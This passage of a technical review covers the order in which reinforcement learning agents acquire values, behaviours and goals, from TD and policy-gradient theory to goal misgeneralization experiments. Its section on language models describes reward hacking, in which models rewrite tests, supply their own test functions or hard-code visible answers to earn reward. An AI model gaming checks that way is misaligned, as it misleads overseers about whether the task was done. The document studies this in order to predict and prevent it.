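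In one example, an agent on a ring of 20 states steps left or right with equal probability. The kernel is a bell-shaped function of distance whose width is a tenth of the ring, scaled so that its largest eigenvalue is 1. The table gives half-lives for $\gamma=0.99$.

| Pattern of values around the ring | $p$ | TD, one weight per state | Monte Carlo, smooth kernel | TD, smooth kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
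| Constant | 1 | 69 | 0.69 | 69 |
| One cycle | 0.95 | 12 | 0.84 | 14 |
| Two cycles | 0.81 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| Three cycles | 0.59 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 9.8 |
| Five cycles | 0 | 0.69 | 96 | 96 |

With the smooth kernel, Monte Carlo training learns the constant first, while TD learning learns the two-cycle wave first. Both methods learn the five-cycle wave last among these patterns. Predicting the order for a network in the lazy regime therefore requires knowing both the kernel and the transitions between states.

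On the ring, states that look alike are also close in time, but in other environments they can be many steps apart, like two identical-looking rooms on either side of a wall. In such cases the eigenvectors of $K$ and $P$ differ, and Lyle and colleagues note that the rates have no general closed form. Sometimes the combined matrix is not positive definite, and the argument for convergence fails.

The delay also affects value estimates at states the agent never trains on. A smooth kernel extends smooth functions well to new states, but TD learning acquires the smooth components late, so early in training there is little useful information to extend. Stopping early can therefore leave out the smooth part of the target, which it would keep in ordinary kernel regression.

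### Sampling noise, learning rate and reward shaping

These equations average over all possible outcomes of each step, whereas a real agent learns from sampled steps. Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, derive learning curves that include this sampling noise. They fix the policy, describe each state by fixed features $\psi(s)$, and estimate its value as $w\cdot\psi(s)$, where $w$ are the learned weights. Each update uses a fresh batch of $B$ episodes.

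The average course of learning depends on the matrix

$$A=\bar\Sigma-\gamma\,\bar\Sigma_{+}$$

where $\bar\Sigma$ holds the correlations between features at the same moment and $\bar\Sigma_+$ those between features one step apart. With learning rate $\eta$, the average error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is multiplied by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each update. If every state has its own feature, this reduces to the table model. The eigenvalues can be complex numbers, in which case the error oscillates as it shrinks.

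To calculate the noise, Bordelon and colleagues replace the real sequences of features with random Gaussian sequences that have the same means and correlations. They do not prove that this replacement is valid for TD learning, and it can fail when there are few features. The derivation also assumes many features and large batches, though the predictions remained accurate for batches of a single episode. In one test, an agent moved at random over a two-dimensional grid, with each feature responding to one patch of the grid, and the theory closely matched training on the real features.

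In the same grid, a dense reward function led to faster learning than a sparse one, because more of the dense reward's value function lay along the fast eigenvectors.

Sampling noise also puts a floor under the error. In supervised learning, a network that can represent the target exactly eventually has no error on any example, and the noise disappears. In the example with the two rooms, the target for the red room is about 51 if the next room is red and 50 if it is blue. Even when the estimate is exactly right, every sampled step pushes it up or down by about half a unit. Bordelon and colleagues find that the squared value error levels off at a height proportional to

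$$\frac{\eta\,\gamma^2}{B}$$

when this quantity is small. Halving the learning rate or doubling the batch halves the floor, and a larger discount factor raises it. Unlike a plateau near a saddle point, this one does not end if training continues at the same settings. When Bordelon and colleagues evaluated a fixed MountainCar policy, the floors followed the predicted dependence on learning rate and batch size.

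Lowering the learning rate during training removes the floor on the error, but lowering it too fast stops learning before the slow components have converged. If the learning rate falls as $n^{-0.2}$ after $n$ updates, the error eventually falls at the same pace, so a thousand times as many updates reduce it only about fourfold. In simulations, the best pace for lowering the learning rate was close to the theory's prediction.

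Reward shaping changes which components the network has to learn. The designer picks a function $\phi$ of the state and adds $\phi(s)-\gamma\phi(s')$ to each reward. These additions cancel along an episode, leaving each value shifted by $\phi(s)$. In the two rooms, choosing $\phi=-50$ everywhere subtracts 0.5 from every reward and changes the true values to 0.5 and −0.5. This removes the slow constant component, so learning finishes within a few time units. Bordelon and colleagues show that shaping which only rescales the target leaves the speeds and the plateau unchanged. Shaping that turns the target towards directions in which the features vary strongly can speed up learning.

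### How early targets affect the features of deep agents

Lyle and colleagues argue that the order in which TD learning acquires values also affects which features a deep network develops. Early targets vary sharply between neighbouring states, and a network that fits them may learn to treat each state separately. Their analysis of finite-size gradient steps supports this because it contains a term that discourages updates to one state from changing the values of others. In a direct test, networks trained on rapidly varying functions and then on a real value function fitted the training states but interpolated badly between them.

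The effect was measured in agents by taking one training step on each of many transitions and recording how each step changed the value of every state. The update rank is the rank of the resulting matrix, ignoring negligible parts. A lookup table has full rank because each step changes the value of only one state, while a network with a single weight has rank one.

Agents trained on Atari games with deep Q-learning, a TD method that estimates the value of each action, started with a low update rank that rose considerably within about five million frames. The agents came to resemble lookup tables in games with frequent rewards, but the rank stayed low without rewards. Lyle and colleagues also compared networks that estimate values with networks that choose actions in ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. A value network trained only by TD learning had the highest update rank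 early in training in every game.

They then trained fresh networks to copy the finished agents' policies. The gap between scores on training levels and new levels stayed the same or shrank, and in several games the copies scored significantly better on new levels. The copies were trained without TD updates and on fixed targets, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences. Update rank measures how widely learning spreads between states, so these results also do not show which features the agents learned first.

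### Models in which the features change

Tang and Munos (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, study a two-layer linear network that learns a table of state features and the output weights together. They prove that TD learning is gradient descent on a weighted value error if the environment is reversible, meaning that in the long run the agent makes each move as often as its reverse. In 100 random environments, most of which were probably not reversible, the error still tended to fall, though not always steadily.

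Their result makes the formulas for two-layer linear networks usable here. Suppose transitions are symmetric, and each component of the value function has its own pair of small, balanced weights. If the reward has strength $\rho$ along a component with eigenvalue $p$, the learned strength $u$ obeys

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,\big(\rho-(1-\gamma p)\,u\big)$$

This is the equation for inputs of unequal variance, with $1-\gamma p$ in place of the variance. The reward sets the growth rate, and smoothness mainly determines the final strength, $\rho/(1-\gamma p)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\rho=1$ and a starting strength of 0.001, a component with $p=0$ is half learned at $3.5\tau$ and the constant component ($p=1$) at $5.8\tau$. With fixed features, the constant component takes 100 times as long as the other. If the reward is three times stronger along the constant component, that component is half learned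 at $2.1\tau$, before the other. Feature learning can therefore reverse the order of TD learning, as it can in supervised learning.

When all the components share their hidden units and there is one reward function, the first value estimate that a network learns from small initial weights is a scaled copy of the reward. States that give immediate reward therefore gain value before states that only lead to reward. Tang and Munos propose also training the network to predict values for many randomly generated rewards, and report that this improved the learned features in small environments and Atari games.

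*On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses nonlinear networks on an artificial task with $H$ stages and a reward only at the last. The reward depends on the action and on a quadratic function $g$ of $d$ inputs, and each stage has its own two-layer ReLU network. The last stage can start learning at the first update, the one before it at the second, and so on backwards. An earlier stage can learn from an inaccurate target. If the next stage estimates the values of its two actions as $c+\beta g$ and $c-\beta g$, the target uses the larger one, $c+\beta|g|$, which still correlates with $g$ when $\beta$ is far too small.

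Li and colleagues also show that the quadratic signal has $2(d+1)$ times as much effect on a step that updates all the weights as on one that updates only the output layer and biases, or 22 times as much for ten inputs. The part of the error due to incomplete training shrinks exponentially once the number of updates exceeds the order of $Hd$. However, their guarantee bounds only the largest error over all stages, and in their task the choice of action matters much less at earlier stages. With ten inputs, its effect on the value shrinks by a factor of at least 480 with each stage further from the reward, so a network could satisfy the bound without having learned which action is better at the start.

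Other recent models omit either the order of learning or bootstrapping. Settai and colleagues let the features of very wide two-layer networks change and prove that TD learning converges if added noise and regularization outweigh the movement of the target. Their theorem gives one overall rate, not separate times for different features. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target*, derive separate times for a value function that is quadratic in fixed state features. If the features have variance $\sigma^2$, linear terms are learned at a rate proportional to $\sigma^2$ and products of two features at a rate proportional to $\sigma^4/2$, so the products are learned first if the variance exceeds 2. But each episode has only one state, so values cannot spread between states. *Scaling Effects and Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Actor Critic Algorithms*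 (2026) covers networks between the lazy and rich regimes that learn values and a policy together, and *From Ticks to Flows* (2026) derives equations for such agents in continuous environments.

To predict the order in which a deep agent learns features, we would need the learning times of several features that compete within one nonlinear network while its targets change. The two-layer linear equation gives learning times only for symmetric transitions and separate weights. It also assumes a fixed policy, but an agent that acts on its value estimates changes which states it visits, which changes the matrix $P$.

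## The order in which policy-gradient learning acquires behaviour

Temporal-difference learning estimates how good each situation is, whereas policy-gradient methods train the policy itself. The network outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probabilities of actions that led to high reward. Because the agent's behaviour determines its training data, the statistics that set the learning order change as it learns. For example, an agent that rarely tries an action gets little data about what that action leads to. In image classification, these statistics stay fixed because the network's answers don't affect which images it is trained on.

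### One action that pays

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, one of which pays $D$ more than the other on average. The agent takes the better action with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is its only weight. This is the simplest case of a softmax policy, which turns a score for each action into a probability. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, multiplies each reward by the gradient of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. That gradient is $1-p$ for the better action and $-p$ for the other. If the two actions pay $r_1$ and $r_0$ on average, the average update is

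$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=p\,(1-p)\,r_1-(1-p)\,p\,r_0=D\,p\,(1-p)$$

A small change in $\theta$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=D\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

A classifier with the same single weight, trained with cross-entropy to give the same answer, obeys $dp/dt=p(1-p)^2$. With $D=1$, the policy-gradient equation differs only by an extra factor of $p$, because the agent has to take the action to learn from it. The table gives the time to reach $p=\tfrac12$.

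| Starting probability | Classifier | Policy gradient, $D=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 13.3 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 108 |
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 1,013 |

The classifier's time grows with the logarithm of $1/p$, while the agent's time grows roughly with $1/p$. For other values of $D$, the agent's time is the last column divided by $D$. If an agent happens to produce a proxy for the intended behaviour in 10% of its attempts and the intended behaviour in 1%, and both earn the same reward, it learns the proxy about eight times as fast. The intended behaviour would need about eight times the reward to be learned as quickly.

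Random exploration narrows the gap in learning times. Suppose the better action gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the agent picks an action at random 10% of the time, with the same update rule. The agent then tries the better action at least 5% of the time, however small $p$ is. The learning times fall to about 11 from $p=0.1$ and 42 from $p=0.01$, so the eightfold gap becomes less than fourfold. This works because there are only two actions. If the intended behaviour takes a long sequence of steps, random choices will rarely produce it.

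The comparison so far treats the proxy and the intended behaviour as separate problems. When they compete in the same situation, the proxy's lead can become permanent. Take a softmax policy over three actions, each with its own weight: a proxy that starts at 10%, the intended action at 1%, and a useless action at 89%. The first two pay 1 and the last pays nothing. Each weight changes at the rate $p_i(r_i-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward, and it follows that

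$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_{\text{proxy}}}{p_{\text{intended}}}=(p_{\text{proxy}}-p_{\text{intended}})\,(1-p_{\text{proxy}}-p_{\text{intended}})$$

The right-hand side is positive as long as the proxy is more common than the intended action, so the proxy's relative lead keeps growing. The intended action's probability rises from 1% to about 1.8%, falls to 0.8% by the time the proxy reaches 95%, and continues towards zero, even though both actions always earn the same reward.

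If the reward for the intended action is 1.5 instead, that action eventually dominates. But once the proxy dominates, the intended action's advantage is only 0.5. If the intended action's probability is still about 1% at that point, it takes roughly sixteen times as long to reach one half as the proxy did. Stopping training in between would leave a competent agent that follows the proxy. These equations describe how often an agent takes an action, but they don't establish whether it pursues the proxy as a goal.

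### The RL perceptron

Most tasks give a reward only after many choices. Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023) solved a model of this case in *The RL Perceptron*. In each episode, an agent makes $T$ choices between two actions. Before each choice, it receives a fresh list of random Gaussian numbers and picks an action by the sign of their weighted sum. A fixed "teacher" defines the correct action in the same way, using its own weights. The agent never sees the correct actions. In the basic version, it receives a reward at the end of the episode if every choice was correct. The update strengthens all the choices in a rewarded episode.

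When the number of inputs is very large, two quantities describe the whole course of training: the length of the agent's weights and their overlap with the teacher's. The overlap $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights. A single choice is correct with probability $P=1-\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, which is 1/2 when $\rho=0$ and 2/3 when $\rho=0.5$. Let $\eta_1$ be the learning rate after a success and $\eta_2$ the learning rate after a failure, if failures carry a penalty. With the length of the weights held at 1 (in suitable units), the equations of Patel and colleagues combine into

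$$\frac{d\rho}{dt}=\frac{\eta_1+\eta_2}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(1-\rho^2)\,P^{\,T-1}-\frac{\rho}{2T}\Big[\eta_1^2P^{\,T}+\eta_2^2\,(1-P^{\,T})\Big]$$

Time here is the number of episodes divided by the number of inputs. The first term pulls the weights towards the teacher's. The second comes from the randomness of individual updates and pushes them away.

Without a penalty, the factor $P^{\,T-1}$ creates a plateau that lengthens as $T$ grows. In a task with 12 choices per episode, an untrained agent succeeds in one episode out of 4,096 and learns nothing from the others. When the overlap reaches 0.5, the first term is about 18 times as large as at the start. With a single choice per episode, it would shrink by a quarter. The ordinary supervised perceptron has no plateau, so in this model the delay comes from the reward rather than the network.

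A penalty for failure makes the agent update after every episode, which speeds up early learning. It also adds noise to the update after every failed episode, and early on almost every episode fails. With 13 choices, $\eta_1=1$ and $\eta_2=0.5$, these two effects first balance at an overlap of about 0.017. An agent that starts from random weights gets stuck there, choosing correctly about 50.6% of the time, although a second stable point exists at an overlap of about 0.95. Patel and colleagues call this regime "hybrid-hard". With $\eta_2=0.2$, the low-overlap stable point disappears, and they call the regime easy. In simulations with 900 inputs, random fluctuations occasionally moved an agent away from the low-overlap point.

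The designer can also relax the condition for reward by counting an episode as a success if at least $n$ of the $T$ choices are correct. This makes rewards more frequent early in training, but it also reinforces wrong choices. A follow-up paper, *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026), calculates both effects for a constant learning rate and weights of unrestricted length. Requiring 9 correct choices out of 10 makes accuracy rise nine times as fast at first as requiring all 10. Late in training, increasing the number of episodes from 100 to 10,000 (in the model's units) roughly halves the error under the lenient rule and cuts it sevenfold under the strict one.

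The 2023 paper tested this trade-off on two games. In a modified version of Bossfight, agents with a single layer of weights had to dodge projectiles for 100 steps. Agents trained with one life learned more slowly than agents trained with four, but eventually did better when both were tested with one life. The one-life agents also put more weight on the pixels that helped them dodge. In Pong, agents with a deep network received a reward if they kept the ball in play for a set number of steps. Longer requirements slowed learning, but agents trained on 50 steps eventually survived longer than those trained on 30, and agents trained on 70 survived longer than those trained on 50. Agents trained on 90 steps had not caught up when training stopped.

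The model leaves out much of what makes reinforcement learning hard, including the effect of an agent's actions on what it sees next. The agent also has only one direction to learn, so the equations can predict when it becomes competent, but not which of several behaviours it acquires first.

### Ray interference

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied an agent that has several things to learn with shared weights. In their smallest example, the agent faces one of two situations and has two actions. Action 1 pays in situation 1, and action 2 pays in situation 2. Each situation has its own weight, and a third weight, shared between them, shifts the policy towards one action or the other everywhere. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of the correct action in each situation, and write $q_1$ for $J_1(1-J_1)$ and $q_2$ for $J_2(1-J_2)$. Policy gradient gives

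$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt}=2q_1^2-q_1q_2$$

and the same equation with 1 and 2 exchanged. The first term is the two-action equation again, doubled because two weights contribute. The second is interference: learning to take action 2 in one situation makes the agent more likely to take it in the other.

If $2q_1$ is smaller than $q_2$, the agent gets worse at situation 1 while it improves at situation 2. Suppose it starts at $J_1=0.02$ and $J_2=0.1$. By the time $J_2$ reaches 0.9, $J_1$ has fallen to about 0.003. The agent now almost never takes the correct action in situation 1, so it receives almost no reward to learn from in that situation. Even without further interference, learning situation 1 from that point would take over six times as long as from $J_1=0.02$. $J_1$ also keeps falling for a while, because the second term is still the larger one.

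Schaul and colleagues show that the plateau depends on both interference from shared weights and training data that depends on the agent's own actions. A classifier with the same shared weight has the same interference, but it receives the correct answer for every example, so it keeps learning at a reasonable speed and has no saddle points. An agent with separate weights for each situation still has saddle points, but its path is much less likely to pass near one. Training on uniformly random actions also removes the plateaus. When both conditions were present and runs started with an average success rate of 10%, about 20% of runs passed through a plateau where performance rose by less than 0.00001 per unit of time.

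With eight situations, the agent typically learned about three before its first plateau and the rest one at a time, and each plateau lasted far longer than the one before. These curves resemble those of a deep linear network, but Schaul and colleagues treat the comparison as speculative. In the linear network, performing poorly on a mode doesn't reduce the data about it, and progress on one mode may not undo progress on another. Zhang and colleagues cite Schaul and colleagues' paper as a case of simplicity bias in reinforcement learning.

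In the eight-situation example, every situation is equally hard and offers the same reward, so the order depends on the starting weights, which initially make the policy better at some situations than others. Schaul and colleagues suspect that plateaus in Atari games arise when skills such as collecting pellets and avoiding ghosts interfere, but they did not test this. They also note that many deep agents trained on several tasks show no visible plateaus.

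### Language models trained on checked answers

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each one, subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat each prompt as a choice between a few recurring ways of answering it, which they call modes. If the checker makes no mistakes and there is one correct and one incorrect mode, the probability $g$ of a correct answer obeys

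$$\frac{dg}{dt}=\eta\,[\,g\,(1-g)\,]^{3/2}$$

The power is 3/2 instead of 2 because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the updates when success is rare. In units of $1/\eta$, the time to reach one half is 5.3 from a starting probability of 0.1 and 19.7 from 0.01. A behaviour that starts ten times as common is therefore learned about four times as fast, compared with eight times under REINFORCE. But the equation assumes very large groups. At a starting probability of 0.01, 92% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer and so produce no update. The advantage of the more common behaviour then rises towards tenfold.

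A mode that starts with zero probability stays at zero, since the model never samples it. When several modes earn reward, Rad and colleagues prove that the one with the highest starting probability takes over, as the proxy did in the three-action example. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds a similar loss of diversity under basic policy gradients and reports that Q-learning reduces this loss.

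Real checkers make mistakes. Let $J$ now stand for the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Rad and colleagues show that if $J$ is positive, errors slow learning but don't change the final result. If $J$ is negative, the model learns to give wrong answers. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, on Python problems with artificially corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of $J$.

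This result assumes that the checker errs equally often on every wrong answer. Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a flaw in the checker without doing the task, violates this assumption, because a hack is a particular wrong answer that the checker accepts nearly every time. In the equations, such a hack is another rewarded mode. If it starts out more common than the genuine solution, the policy learns the hack instead, even when $J$ is positive on average.

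Training before reinforcement learning also changes the starting probabilities. In the 2026 model by Patel and colleagues, an agent learns first from labelled steps and then from rewards for whole episodes. If the first stage raises the chance of a correct choice from 50% to 75%, the chance of completing a 12-step episode rises about 130-fold and the plateau shortens accordingly. Similarly, when they trained OLMo-2 1B on school mathematics problems, models that began with supervised training improved quickly, while reward stayed near zero at first for models without it. In a version of the theory with several pretrained skills, reinforcement learning strengthened the skills that the task used and only mildly weakened the others.

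### Hacks and genuine solutions

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models on programming problems in a setting that allowed them to rewrite the tests. The models first tried to rewrite the tests but failed and earned no reward. They then turned to solving the problems, and when that brought too little reward, they returned to rewriting the tests with a different strategy. The same three phases appeared in all five runs of each model. A two-action equation cannot produce this reversal because its probability moves in only one direction. A mathematical model with separate modes for failed rewriting, genuine attempts and successful rewriting could produce it, if successful rewriting started out very rare but earned reward more reliably than genuine attempts.

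Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, measured the onset of hacking, which they defined as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. Their 325 runs used two sizes of the Qwen3 model and two kinds of flaw. One flaw let the model supply its own test function, and the other let it hard-code the answers to visible examples. According to earlier work by Li that they cite, the initial frequency of hacks helps predict the onset. In their runs, though, a model that hacked more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach onset. The starting probability in the two-action equation is therefore not enough to forecast when onset will occur.

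The training recipe explains part of the difference. Sampling more answers per prompt made hacking start earlier. If 1% of answers are hacks, a group of 16 contains at least one about 15% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47%. Putting easy problems first also made hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering leaves the hard problems together at the end, where genuine solutions are too rare to compete with hacks.

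They built a simulator of these effects instead of solving equations for them. It gives each prompt a probability of a correct answer, a hack or anything else, and uses data from real runs to model how reinforcing an answer to one prompt changes the answers to others. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, they used it to predict the onset for eight new recipes on the larger one. The predicted median was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each recipe. They also used the simulator to choose four orderings of the problems, which delayed the onset in real training by 96.6% on average relative to four standard orderings.

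Ghosh and Nimmaturi (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, come closer to a solvable theory. They reduce training to the equation for a damped oscillator, in which the optimizer's momentum acts as inertia, and they claim that the equation helps distinguish reward hacking from other failures. But it summarizes the model by its average reward, so it cannot predict whether that reward comes first from hacks or from genuine solutions. The simulator separates the two, but it needs earlier runs on the same pool of problems and a detector that already recognizes the hack.

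## Experiments on which goal an agent learns

The checkers in the hacking experiments rewarded the wrong behaviour. Agents can also learn an unintended goal when every reward is correct, because pursuing another goal may earn the same rewards throughout training. Researchers have mostly studied this in small video games, where they can build levels in which the two goals lead to different behaviour.

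### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, an agent starts at the left and earns a reward only by getting past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that trains a policy (the actor) alongside a value network (the critic). When they placed the coin at random, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

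An agent that runs to the right hits many coins by accident, so its success rate alone doesn't show whether it is looking for them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done better because it avoided monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents scored almost the same when the coin was invisible. Langosco and colleagues, however, found that their agents missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would, so the coin may have had a small effect.

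When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents were much less likely to skip it in the test levels, and randomizing it in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues instead trained agents with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and these agents learned to collect it wherever it lay.

Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the internal state of CoinRun agents trained with PPO did not represent the coin at all. The Waterbirds classifiers, by contrast, still represented the bird while relying on the background. If the agents do not represent the coin, refitting the last layer would not make them collect coins.

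### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues produced similar failures in mazes. Agents trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained with cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner still relied on location, unless the region was quite large.

In another maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agents could not rely on its location. In the test, they could choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They chose the gem, which matched the target's colour, 89% of the time.

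A third environment rewarded agents for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so agents did well by collecting every key they could find. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, they still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that use simpler features than the intended goal or earn feedback more often. This fits the policy-gradient equations, in which an agent learns faster from behaviour that already succeeds often. But the researchers did not measure learning speed. Agents learned to run right, and the researchers inferred from this that running right was easier to learn than finding the coin.

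The actor and the critic also learned different proxies. The critic's value estimates were highest at the end wall and did not clearly change when a coin was visible. An actor pursuing what the critic valued would have stopped at the wall, but when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. A theory that predicted the order in which the critic learns values would therefore not have predicted the agent's behaviour.

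### What counts as a goal

Researchers need a rule for when a description of behaviour, such as "run right" or "reach the coin", counts as a goal. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. In one, the agent steers towards a target, and in the other, it has a fixed set of reactions to whatever is in front of it. They call a failure goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and the path is more probable under the first explanation. In a small grid, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the wrong square were goal-directed, and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. They generated these paths by rule rather than with trained agents, and note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

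Shah and colleagues use a looser test. They call a model capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well, and they call its behaviour consistent with a goal if it already does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal. The model need not represent a goal internally, so the definition even covers a classifier that calls any animal in snow a wolf, whose goal would be to detect snow. Under this definition, relying on a shortcut can count as pursuing a proxy, so a positive result is not evidence that a system plans towards an outcome.

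Several goals can fit the same behaviour. In an example by Shah and colleagues, an assistant infers a traveller's preferences from two past bookings. Both times she chose a non-stop night flight over flights with a stop. Her true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night. Weights of +1, −5 and +2 for the same three features fit both choices equally well, and an assistant that adopts them will look for expensive night flights.

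### Goals that separate later

In some of Shah and colleagues' cases, the agent's own success creates a situation in which the intended goal and the learned goal lead to different behavior. In one game, agents gain reward for collecting apples and lose reward when monsters catch them, and a shield destroys a monster on contact. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. In 200-step episodes, they destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes met levels without monsters during training and behaved correctly.

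In another game, agents earn rewards by cutting down trees, which grow back faster when more of them remain. Learning never stops, and the environment never resets. The agents first became good at cutting, removed all the trees in most copies of the environment, and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually they learned to cut trees only when about seven or more remained. They had learned the proxy first and then replaced it with the intended behaviour. They could recover only because the trees grew back at a small rate even from zero. When Shah and colleagues set that rate to zero, the agents drove the trees extinct and could not recover.

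In another experiment, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent followed the bot and did far worse than a random policy, although it could observe its negative rewards. In a separate test, the language model Gopher was given a prompt with ten examples of evaluating expressions with two unknowns by asking the user for each value. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples did not change its weights, so the order in which gradient descent learns features does not explain why it asked a question even when there were no unknowns.

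Shah and colleagues designed many of their cases to produce the failure, so the cases do not show how common it is. They acknowledge that their framework does not predict whether training will produce the intended goal or the proxy, and say that predicting this requires a better understanding of which solutions training favours.

### How rare the distinguishing levels can be

The 2% result in CoinRun leaves open how few such levels are enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return on the true goal, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ the share in deployment, and suppose training finds a policy within $\varepsilon$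 of the best average return.

They prove that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, one of these policies pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and loses more than $\beta C$ there. The proof constructs a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.01$, $\beta=1$ and $C=0.9$, a policy could be within 0.01 of the best return in training and lose more than 0.9 in deployment.

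The same arithmetic also gives an upper bound on the risk. A policy that loses more than 0.9 on every distinguishing level loses more than $0.9\,\alpha$ in training, so it cannot be within 0.01 of the best once $\alpha$ reaches about 1.1%. Between these bounds, the theorem does not determine which policy training finds, because it does not account for any tendency of the network to learn one solution over another.

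A second theorem covers training to minimize regret, the gap between a policy's return on a level and the best possible return there. During training, an adversary chooses the levels to make the policy's regret as large as possible. If a policy ignored the true goal, the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, however rare they were in the original mix. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on this objective is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in deployment, for any mix of the same levels. The result requires that the designers can generate the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct on them.

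The experiments tested both objectives in three grid games, with $\alpha$ between 0.001% and 10%. In the first, cheese usually lies in a corner of a maze. In the second, it usually lies on a dish, which is the proxy. The third is a version of the keys-and-chests game.

| Game | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|
| Cheese in a corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | about 1% |
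| Keys and chests | about 10% |

Below these shares, ordinary training produced agents that did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on distinguishing ones. The threshold differs tenfold between games, so the 2% from CoinRun does not apply generally, and Langosco and colleagues had not tested smaller shares. The two-pathway network took longer to learn the intended feature when counterexamples were rarer, so longer training might lower the threshold. In the game with the dish, however, training for much longer helped only slightly.

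Training against an adversary usually lowered the threshold. For cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most flexible adversary, which also edited levels, succeeded at every positive share when it was given the best possible return on each level. When it had to estimate this from the best return agents had achieved so far, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests, where agents rarely reach a high return by chance. If its edits could create distinguishing levels, this kind of adversary could prevent the failure even when the original mix contained none.

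### Testing preferences across 298 agents

Most of these studies separate one proxy from one intended goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) instead measures how agents with known training histories choose among many objects. The agents move through 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. The reward is 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step, and an episode ends after 200 steps.

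Training used 12 objects, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object with PPO, then trained copies of each agent on every red or black object as a second goal. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. This gave 12 one-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents, and further agents trained with a distractor object in the maze brought the total to 298. The tests added one colour and two shapes that no agent had pursued in training, which made 24 objects. Brown and Young tested every agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

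They first checked whether each agent's choices fitted a consistent ranking. For each agent, they gave every object an Elo score, as in chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. The object with the higher score was the one chosen more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, leaving out near-ties where the shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. Nothing in training had required consistent choices between pairs of objects. Because the scores come from the same agent's choices on other pairs, this figure measures how consistent the agents were, not how well their choices can be predicted from their training.

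The scores showed several patterns in the agents trained without distractors:

- Some features counted for more than others. Shape usually mattered more than colour, crosses mattered most, and black, the colour of the walls, mattered least. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds.
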